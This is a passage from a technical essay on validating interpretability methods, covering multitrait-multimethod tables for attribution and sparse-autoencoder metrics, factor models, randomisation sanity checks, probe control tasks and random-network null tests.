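Gradient methods are more closely related to this family than they seem. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes eight methods, some based on gradients and some on removal, as ways of fitting a simple function to the network near one input. They differ in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the quality of the fit.

Agreement between related methods can therefore seem like stronger evidence than it is. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, applies TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME to German credit data and treats agreement among them as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. The paper says that agreement doesn't prove an explanation correct, but is stronger evidence that the result is not an artefact of one technique. Agreement does help rule out artefacts peculiar to one technique, such as those caused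 by too few random samples. But these three methods could also share artefacts, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both compute Shapley values, KernelSHAP and LIME both fit a weighted linear model, and all three simulate feature removal.

Shared parts do not guarantee agreement, however, as Neely and colleagues found when they compared Grad-SHAP with DeepSHAP on DistilBERT.

A method can also share a part with the metric that grades it. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) grades attribution maps for images with nine metrics, and all of those that remove pixels replace them with the average colour of the dataset. An attribution method that uses the same colour as its baseline may have an advantage. The faithfulness correlation, which Shanklin and colleagues include among their criteria, shows how this can happen. It takes random sets of features, replaces each set with baseline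 values, and correlates the drop in the output with the sum of the attributions for that set. For the sum $x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(2, 3)$, replacing one feature at a time with zero lowers the output by 2 and by 3. The integrated gradients from a baseline of $(0, 0)$, which are $(2, 3)$, get a perfect 1. Those from a baseline of $(0, 3)$, which are $(2, 0)$, get −1, although they are an equally correct answer to a different question. (With only two features the correlation must be 1 or −1, so the example is extreme.)

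Automated interpretability scores share even more of their method. *DECODE* (2026) scores each latent on fuzzing, detection and embedding, and uses a Llama model both to write the descriptions and to do the scoring. It acknowledges that the model may favour its own descriptions, but argues that the risk is smaller because the metrics are classification tasks, not open-ended judgements of quality. The embedding score is a partial check because it compares descriptions with passages numerically, without a judge, but it still depends on descriptions that Llama wrote.

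Test items can contain clues to the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. Neuronpedia's software marked an average of 3.6 tokens for the judge to check in passages where the latent was inactive, but 1.9 where it was active. Chen wrote a rule that counts the marks without using the description or the text. Given the number of marks in the inactive passages, the rule reached an accuracy of 0.969 (averaged over active and inactive passages), compared with 0.838 for the language models. A version without that information scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

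This doesn't show that the language models used the clue. When Chen rebuilt the items so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of one of the original judges, Llama 3.1 70B, barely changed. Chen also found no evidence that published rankings of latents are wrong. A clue would bias the correlations in an MTMM matrix only if it raised some latents' scores more than others and the metrics shared that pattern, since raising every score by the same amount leaves correlations unchanged.

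### An MTMM table for concept metrics

In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) applied Campbell and Fiske's method to interpretability metrics. The two constructs were faithfulness (how much a concept affects the model's output) and readability (how easily people can understand the concept). They studied 200 concepts from a middle layer of Pythia-70M, half neurons and half SAE latents, and repeated the analysis on other layers and on GPT-2.

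They built seven faithfulness metrics by changing a concept's activation in one of two ways and measuring the effect. One way nudges the activations $h$ very slightly in the concept's direction $v$. The other, ablation, removes the concept, which for a linear concept means

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

Li and colleagues then recorded the change in the model's loss, in its whole output distribution, in the score of the token it had predicted, or in the score of the correct token. (They omitted one of the eight combinations because it was too slow to compute.)

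For readability, they used an automated interpretability score based on GPT-4 and six measures of whether the words linked to a concept belong together. Some of the six used the input words that activate the concept, and others used the output words that the concept makes more likely. Two were based on how often words occur together, and the other four compared word embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent words, by distance or cosine similarity.

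Li and colleagues first checked each metric's reliability and required it to be at least 0.9. Four metrics failed. The GPT-4 score varied too much when they repeated it. The two word-count measures and the change in loss after a slight nudge varied too much between batches of text. They put the remaining ten metrics in the MTMM table, with Cronbach's alpha on the diagonal.

The faithfulness metrics correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average (Kendall's τ), and with the readability metrics at 0.0 to 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that the metrics were valid measures of two distinct constructs. But faithfulness metrics agreed more closely when they changed the activations in the same way or measured the same kind of effect, so shared methods probably explain at least some of the 0.5 correlation.

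The table can't show how much of the agreement is shared-method bias, because no procedure in it measures both faithfulness and readability. The metrics that produce the low correlations between the two constructs also use mostly different procedures. Subtracting those correlations from 0.5 would remove any bias that faithfulness metrics share with readability metrics, but not the bias that faithfulness metrics share only with each other, for example from using ablation.

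Part of the table has the design Campbell and Fiske wanted. Li and colleagues measured the readability of the input words and of the output words, each by distance and by cosine similarity. Measures of the same kind of readability agreed moderately, while those of different kinds correlated below 0.15. This is good evidence that the two kinds of readability differ, but weaker evidence of convergent validity, because both methods use the same embeddings of the same words. Even so, cosine similarity correlated with human ratings of input readability at 0.56, and distance at only 0.19.

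The SAE latents scored better on average than the neurons on every metric that Li and colleagues compared. Combining the two groups can also create a correlation between two metrics, even if the metrics are unrelated within each group. Calculating the correlations separately for neurons and latents would remove this effect.

Nobody seems to have published another MTMM table of interpretability metrics since, but researchers have used the design in neighbouring fields. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes it for testing language models, with direct questions, paraphrases and questions in other languages as the methods. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlates a new personality questionnaire for language models with an established human one. Both questionnaires rely on models' descriptions of themselves, so the paper's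 separate comparison with ratings of the models' behaviour is a more independent test.

*EviDial* (2026), a paper on predicting depression, treats nine symptoms as traits and five assessment protocols as methods. The average correlation was 0.74 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.31 for different symptoms under the same protocol. After subtracting each participant's own average, these fell to 0.62 and −0.07. The subtraction removes anything that raises all of a person's scores together, but it also lowers the correlations between symptoms, because each person's remaining scores must average zero. Researchers could likewise subtract each latent's average in a table like Li and colleagues', but they would need to allow for the same lowering of correlations.

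### Scoring latents without written explanations

Another approach is to remove something the methods share and check whether they still agree. Most automated interpretability scores depend on a written description, so a poor description can make a clear latent look uninterpretable. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) developed two scores that need no description. Paulo and Belrose call a latent interpretable if a person can distinguish passages that activate it from passages that don't.

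In their intruder test, a person or a language model sees five short passages and has to find the one that doesn't activate the latent. The activating tokens are highlighted in the other four, and roughly the same number of random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents from SAEs for the small language model SmolLM2. They were right 64% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Their scores correlated at 0.83 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5.

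Their other score, example embedding, is cheaper because it needs only a small model that turns passages into vectors. A latent scores well if its activating passages are closer to one another than to other passages. Paulo and Belrose compared both scores with fuzzing and detection:

| | Example embedding | Intruder (human) | Intruder (language model) | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intruder (human)** | 0.78 | | | |
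| **Intruder (language model)** | 0.77 | 0.75 | | |
| **Fuzzing** | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.78 | |
| **Detection** | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Fuzzing and detection both use a written description, but fuzzing agrees with the human results as well as the language model's intruder score does, while detection agrees much less. Descriptions therefore don't explain the pattern. Highlighting might, because detection is the only score in the table for which the evaluator sees no highlighted tokens. The same pattern appeared for latents from Gemma 2 9B and Pythia-160M.

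Another result supports this explanation. Paulo and Belrose first tried an ordinary embedding model, which they suspected could not interpret the highlighting. Its scores correlated more closely with detection (0.60) than with fuzzing (0.50) or the human results (0.42). After they trained it further on highlighted passages, its correlation rose to 0.87 with fuzzing and 0.78 with the human results, but fell to 0.52 with detection. The training passages came from latents that had scored well on both fuzzing and detection. If this selection had built in some agreement, the correlation with detection should have risen too.

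Highlighting shows evaluators which word activated the latent, and without it they may miss a real pattern, so it isn't necessarily a bias. The table covers only one trait, so it can't show whether highlighting biases the scores. Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the gold standard, but their human test also used highlighting, so detection's low correlation with human judgement doesn't prove that detection is the worse measure. They could add a second trait, such as how strongly a latent affects the model's output, and have evaluators judge both traits with and without highlighting.

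### A study for attribution methods

An MTMM study is easier to design for attribution methods than for latents, because every attribution method can explain more than one output. The traits could be a word's contributions to two classes, as in the sport and finance example. The classifier needs more than two classes, because with only two, evidence for one is usually evidence against the other, and the contributions would be nearly equal and opposite. For the same reason, the methods should explain the raw class scores and not the probabilities, which must add up to one.

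The choice of classes affects the result because the difference between 0.70 and 0.40 equals $\tau(1 - r_T)$. If $r_T$, the correlation between the true contributions to the two classes, were 0.5, the difference would shrink to 0.15. If it were −0.5, perhaps because sporting words count against "finance", the difference would grow to 0.45 and exaggerate the trait's share. Campbell and Fiske recommend including traits that should be independent. A researcher could also use several pairs of classes and check whether the result depends on the pair.

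The methods should share as few parts as possible. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of all-zero embeddings, could represent the gradient family. A removal method could replace each word with alternatives that a language model suggests in its place. Raw attention weights would be a poor choice because they don't depend on which class the researcher wants to explain, so the correlation between classes would be exactly 1. A second removal method, nearly identical to the first but replacing words with a blank, would also be useful. Comparing the two would show how much agreement rises when methods share most of their procedure.

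Each word in a text would be one unit, so every method would have to score whole words rather than fragments. The researcher should calculate the correlations within each text and then average them. Otherwise, texts with unusually large class scores could produce high correlations for every pair of methods and classes. Words in the same text aren't independent, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole texts. To estimate reliability, the researcher could rerun the removal method with new replacement words. Integrated gradients gives the same scores every time unless the procedure changes, such as by adding a small random shift to the baseline.

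The researcher must also decide whether to keep the signs of the attributions. Ignoring them would probably raise the correlations between classes, because words like "the" would score low for both and words like "profit" higher for both. Whether this increase is a method effect depends on the research question. Campbell and Fiske point out that an influence one tester considers unwanted may be the trait another wants to measure. The part common to both classes shows which words matter to the classifier in general, but it should be removed if the question is why this article was labelled "finance".

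Before running the study, the researcher should write down the smallest difference between the same-class and different-class correlations that would count as success. Correlations of 0.70 for the same class and 0.65 for different classes would mean the methods agree about which words matter but hardly at all about what those words contribute to each class.

A large difference would still not reveal a bias that methods share on only one trait, because the formulas assume that a method adds the same part to its scores for every trait. Suppose that putting a blank beside a number raises the "finance" score because the training articles contained many tables with missing entries. Two methods that both use blanks would then underestimate how much the words beside numbers contribute to "finance", while their scores for "sport" stayed correct. The shared error would appear in the matrix as part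 of the "finance" trait. The best protection is to use different replacements in different methods.

### Factor models

Comparing correlations by eye is crude, especially when some methods contain more bias than others. Confirmatory factor analysis estimates how much of the variation in each score comes from the trait, the method and error. The researcher specifies which unobserved factors affect each score, and software finds the strengths of those effects (called loadings) and the factor correlations that best reproduce the whole correlation matrix. The standard model for MTMM data has one factor for each trait and one for each method, and allows correlations among the traits and among the methods. The analysis also measures how well the model fits the data.

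Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that software fitting the standard model often fails to find a solution or finds an impossible one, such as a negative variance. This has happened even with data that researchers simulated from the model itself.

The sport and finance example shows one reason. All three rows below produce exactly the same correlations (0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40):

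| Trait variance | Correlation between traits | Method variance | Correlation between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.1 | 0 |

Each correlation in the matrix is the sum of a trait term and a method term. Adding 0.3 to every trait term and subtracting 0.3 from every method term leaves all the sums unchanged, which turns the first row into the second. When all the loadings are equal, the data can't distinguish the rows, however many traits, methods or words the study includes. Unequal loadings can make one solution fit best, but when the loadings are nearly equal, the choice depends on tiny differences in the data, so the estimates are unstable.

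Campbell and Fiske discuss a real case of this ambiguity. Tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge used either words or pictures. In one analysis, a general factor common to all four combinations of subject and format accounted for 61% of the systematic variance. That factor could be workshop experience, which is relevant to both kinds of knowledge, or skill at multiple-choice questions, which all the tests used. They thought the factor would remain uninterpretable until someone added traits and methods that differed more.

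Researchers often add a restriction to make the model work, but the restriction can determine the result. One common restriction is that method factors are uncorrelated. In the example, this selects the third row and puts the trait variance at 0.7, when the true value is 0.3. Another is to drop the factor for one method. That method then becomes the standard for the traits, so all of its reliable variance, 0.80 in the example, counts as trait variance. Assuming that the traits are uncorrelated gives the right answer here, but only because the example was built with uncorrelated traits. In a real study, evidence for that assumption has to come from outside the matrix.

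As a compromise, Marsh and colleagues suggest measuring each combination of trait and method with several indicators, using a factor model only to correct for random error, and then testing Campbell and Fiske's criteria on the corrected correlations. In an attribution study, the indicators could be repeated runs with different replacement words. In the example, the correction divides each correlation by the reliability of 0.80, so 0.70 becomes 0.875 and 0.40 becomes 0.50. The difference, 0.375, is the trait's share of the reliable variance. The correction removes random error but not shared bias, so the correlation between different traits measured by different methods rises instead of disappearing.

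## What do sanity checks with randomised models and random baselines establish?

Campbell and Fiske tested discriminant validity by comparing scores for different traits. Interpretability researchers can also run sanity checks, such as comparing a trained network with one that has learned nothing. If an attribution map looks the same after researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers, the map isn't evidence of what the network learned, however sensible it looks.

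A sanity check can only rule out what it removes. A network with random weights still has the same architecture and still receives real images or text, so a score that survives may reflect either of these. The checks in use remove different things:

| What researchers randomise | What stays the same | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | Architecture and inputs | The score reflects what the network learned |
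| The labels in the training data | Architecture, inputs and the training procedure | The map reflects how inputs relate to their true labels |
| The labels a probe has to predict | The trained network's activations | The probe reads the property instead of memorising answers |
| Part of an SAE | The trained network's activations and the rest of the SAE's training | The SAE found the network's own features |

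### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two such tests for image attribution maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they randomised a trained network's weights, one block of layers after another, from the output back to the input, and compared the new map with the original after each step. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so a map that explains how images relate to their true labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

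"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a GradCAM map, also failed.

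Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In their maps of a bird, the bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the weights in several blocks of layers. The original and new maps ranked pixels similarly when the signs of the scores were ignored, but with the signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input remains visible in the map whatever the network does. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white (1), the rest are black (0), and two networks have unrelated, normally distributed gradients. The expected correlation between their signed maps is zero, but the absolute values correlate at 0.58 because both maps are zero at the same black pixels.

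Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to edge detectors and used a network with one convolutional layer to show how the resemblance can arise. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. The same ReLUs are active throughout an area of plain colour, so the gradient is constant there and changes only at edges. Even a random filter will therefore produce a map that outlines the objects in a picture. Adebayo and colleagues accept that such a map may contain some information about the architecture, but it can't help debug what the network learned.

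### Was the weight test fair?

A map might also stay the same because it was right for both the trained and the random network. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so any network that responds to the image will respond to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks for which trained and random networks should respond to different things. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. They also combined pairs of ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one photograph determine the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered for the trained network's task, and its maps looked different for a random network.

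This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but Yona and Greenfeld had built the tasks and so knew which object should stand out. Comparing two networks trained for different tasks on the same images is also a stricter test than comparing a trained network with a random one. Their experiment doesn't show how much guided backpropagation reveals about a network trained on ordinary photographs, where similar maps could mean either that the method is insensitive or that both networks respond to the same object.

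*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient on the weight test. But blurring the patches that guided backpropagation ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs lowered the network's output more than blurring those the gradient ranked highest. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation also beat the gradient on this blurring test.

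Part of the conflict comes from how researchers measure similarity. A common measure, SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is very low, and low similarity counts as success. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

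Randomising from the output end also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers filter out the grass in a photograph, no later layer can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in another group of the same size, and random weights give the first group a positive total. Binder and colleagues prove that the second group's total will exceed the first's at most about 3% of the time. In some networks, skip connections also carry part of the signal past a randomised layer. Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

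Their blurring test may have its own bias, because blurring destroys edges and guided backpropagation highlights them. An edge detector might therefore do well on the test too. Tomsett and colleagues found that an edge detector, which doesn't use the network, came first on one of their deletion metrics.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two fixes in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One averages the maps for 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing them, and randomises the network starting from the input end. With this fix, the gradient and SmoothGrad did worse, while guided backpropagation's results barely changed. But the largest difference between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains about a tenth of that difference.

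The other repair replaces similarity with complexity. It measures the entropy $\xi$ of a histogram of a map's attribution values, then compares the map $e$ for the trained network with the map $\hat{e}$ for a fully random one:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to give a more disordered map once the network's weights are randomised. They measure disorder as the entropy of a histogram of the map's values, and score each method by how much it rises. They tried ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and none reached the entropy of a purely random map. However, the histogram doesn't record where the values are. If randomising the weights moved every highlighted pixel from the bird to the sky but kept the values the same, the score would be zero.

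### Control tasks for probes

A probe can score well by memorising answers. Suppose it predicts whether each word in a sentence is a noun or a verb. If the activations encode each word's identity, the probe can memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, so its high accuracy is poor evidence that the network represents grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to learn them itself. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

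Suppose a large probe gets 97% of the real labels right and 92% of the random ones, a selectivity of 5 points. A simple probe that gets 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points, so its accuracy is better evidence about the network even though it is slightly lower. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging.

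A control task can differ from the real task in other ways, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere. Pure memorisation is the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that was about 94% accurate on parts of speech and 74% on the control, in which each word is assigned a random label. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Each label depends entirely on the word, so activations that identify the word already contain everything needed to predict its label. Control accuracy therefore depends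 on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) suggests an alternative measure that combines a probe's accuracy with the effort needed to reach it.

Researchers can also design a control to test a specific alternative explanation. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, so they must be using information besides position.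 On a scale (AUROC) where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, their average advantage was about 0.28 with a Llama model and 0.26 with a Qwen model.

Control tasks keep the trained network and change the labels. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But the representation may encode the property only because the input does, and a network with random weights might encode it just as well. Testing this requires comparing the trained network with a random one.

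### Random networks as a null hypothesis

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested a very large number of places without correcting for how many would look active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and proposes a statistical test for it.

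The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ copies with random weights. Each run gives a statistic $T$, such as a probe's accuracy. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where the count is the number of random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. A small p-value means that results as good as the trained network's would be rare if its weights were random.

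Méloux and colleagues compared trained models with 20 random networks in each of three experiments. In the first, probes on the language model BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. In the second, probes predicted parts of speech, and only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations for their names. The random networks in this experiment kept the trained model's word embeddings, which already contained some geographic information, but the trained model's final layers still did better.

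The third experiment therefore tested the narrower claim that the later layers add spatial information to what the embeddings provide. Randomising the embeddings too would give a larger difference, but a researcher couldn't tell how much of it came from the later layers.

Twenty random networks also make for a weak test. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and a single random network that matches the trained one raises it to 0.095. This may partly explain the film-review result, especially as the difference from the random networks grew in the later layers. Testing all twelve of BERT's layers makes a false positive more likely, as multiple testing did in the dead-salmon study. A standard correction would require a p-value of about 0.0042 for each layer, and so at least 239 random networks. Even with fully random null networks, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive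 about one time in twenty when there is nothing to find, although Méloux and colleagues write that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain in that case.

They consider the test a very low bar in any case, and argue that the deeper problem arises because many different explanations can fit the same network.

### What random networks keep

Méloux and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues (2025) found interpretable-looking SAE latents in transformers with random weights, much as an fMRI analysis once found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. Anyone who takes interpretable latents as proof that a model has learned concepts has to explain this result.

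One reply is that a random network still preserves information about its input. Adebayo and colleagues had already noted that untrained image networks produce useful representations. An untrained transformer still gives each token its own vector and mixes it with those of nearby tokens, and real text is full of regularities. An SAE could therefore find a latent for the word "the" or for passages of computer code, and the description of that latent could be accurate even though the model hadn't learned the feature it describes.

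Researchers could therefore compare the kinds of latents the two networks produce, as well as their average scores. A latent for a single word should be easy to find in either network. A negation latent that is active on both "not" and "without" should be harder to find in the untrained network, because the random vectors for these two words have no more in common than those for any other pair. If it were as easy to find there as in the trained network, the label "negation" would be doubtful.

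Methods that intervene on a network can have the same problem. In causal abstraction, a researcher tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The researcher chooses an alignment map, which links the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then changes the activations that stand for one variable and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. According to Méloux and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that existing methods of this kind can produce explanations even for random networks.

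A sufficiently complicated alignment map can carry out the algorithm itself, much as a large probe can memorise labels, so its success is not evidence that the network carries out the algorithm. Researchers could prevent this by using only simple maps, but they would then miss any variable that the network stores in a complicated way. They could also fit equally flexible maps to random networks and count only how much better the maps do on the trained network.

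### Partly random sparse autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. The directions an SAE uses to read the model's activations form its encoder, and those it uses to rebuild them form its decoder. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs alongside three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change. Its encoder trains as usual.
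- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but they can move as long as their cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more (an angle of at most about 37 degrees). Its encoder trains as usual.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder train.

If a metric measures whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, fully trained SAEs should do much better on it than these baselines. Korznikov and colleagues compared them on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 or 131,072 latents per SAE and 500 million tokens of training text.

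Their headline results compare a baseline with a fully trained SAE on one layer of Gemma. The automated interpretability score, a detection score from GPT-4o-mini for which guessing would give 0.5, was 0.87 for the baseline and 0.90 for the SAE. For sparse probing, they look for the single latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples. The baseline's accuracy was 0.69, and the SAE's was 0.72. For causal editing, they swap latent values to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and check that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. The baseline scored 0.73, and the SAE scored 0.72.

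These figures come from different baselines. The full results for one type of SAE on that layer are less even:

| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing, best latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing, best five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

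No single baseline comes close to the fully trained SAEs on every metric. Across both models, with three training runs of each SAE, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance (the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces), 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, but "come close on some metrics" would be more accurate.

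Even so, the small gaps are a serious problem for the metrics. A search through tens of thousands of latents will find some that happen to match almost any concept. This is the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the dead salmon study, and it explains why even a frozen encoder's best latent does well above chance at probing.

Causal editing has a different weakness. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On the second Gemma layer and on Llama, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. A Llama baseline with zero explained variance and chance-level probing accuracy still scored 0.485. The near-ties on those layers are therefore weak evidence about either the trained SAEs or the baselines. The near-tie between 0.72 and 0.73 is more informative because both scores are well above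 0.5.

### How random are the baselines?

The baselines still learn a great deal. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Two of the three baselines have a fully trained encoder, so their activations aren't random even when their decoder directions are. The baseline with a frozen encoder is a better test of whether the scores depend on what the encoder learns, and only about 30% of its latents got an interpretability score above 0.7. Some of the frozen decoders also contain information about the model. The version in the table draws its random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations.

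The soft-frozen decoder has more room to learn than its name suggests. Suppose $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $f$ is a feature of the model at right angles to it. The direction

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where the similarity between two random directions is typically around 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within the permitted angle of even one starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. This means that no latent is likely to match the feature closely, but many could still learn to point partly towards it.

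Their tighter constraint is therefore stronger evidence. If a latent must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, its similarity to a feature at right angles to that direction can be at most about 0.31. Under this constraint, the SAE scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on causal editing, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 on both. Korznikov and colleagues also found that one ordinary SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, when most of its decoder directions had barely moved, and ended at 0.86. They suspect that SAEs mainly learn to choose useful combinations of nearly random directions, but don't claim to have confirmed this.

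A defender of SAEs could say that latents are meant to capture features together rather than individually. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents cover much the same region in every run fits this view. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and edit individual latents, which requires each one to mean something. They add that the best baseline was only 3% to 8% behind when the probe could use five latents. But five latents are a limited test of what a whole dictionary represents, and the gap was usually wider with five latents than with one.

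### When good reconstruction misses the features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them. To match the data, they gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

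In one version, every feature was equally common. Three types of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them.

In the other version, some features were thousands of times as common as others, as seems to happen in real models. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7 to 9%, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common.

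Explained variance gives more weight to common features, which partly explains the gap between 71% and 7 to 9%. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct the data well while missing most of the rare features. The version with equally common features is stronger evidence against the idea that good reconstruction shows recovery, because differences in frequency can't explain the failure there.

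TopK's success on artificial data did not carry over to the language model, where its partly random versions were again competitive. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike those in real text. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE, repeating the comparison with several random seeds, and reporting the gap on each metric instead of a single pass or fail.

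### What a pass and a failure license

When a method fails a sanity check, its score isn't evidence of the structure that the check removed. Researchers can still use the method for other purposes. A latent from a random network may accurately describe a pattern in text, and guided backpropagation pointed to the right object in Yona and Greenfeld's tasks. Before rejecting a method, researchers should check whether the comparison hid a real difference, for example by ignoring signs, and whether the same answer could have been correct with and without that structure.

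Passing a sanity check rules out one rival explanation. Random dots pass the weight-randomisation test because they change every time. The gradient also passes, but it misses features whose effect has levelled off. A selective probe may detect information that the model never uses. Each of these problems needs a separate test.

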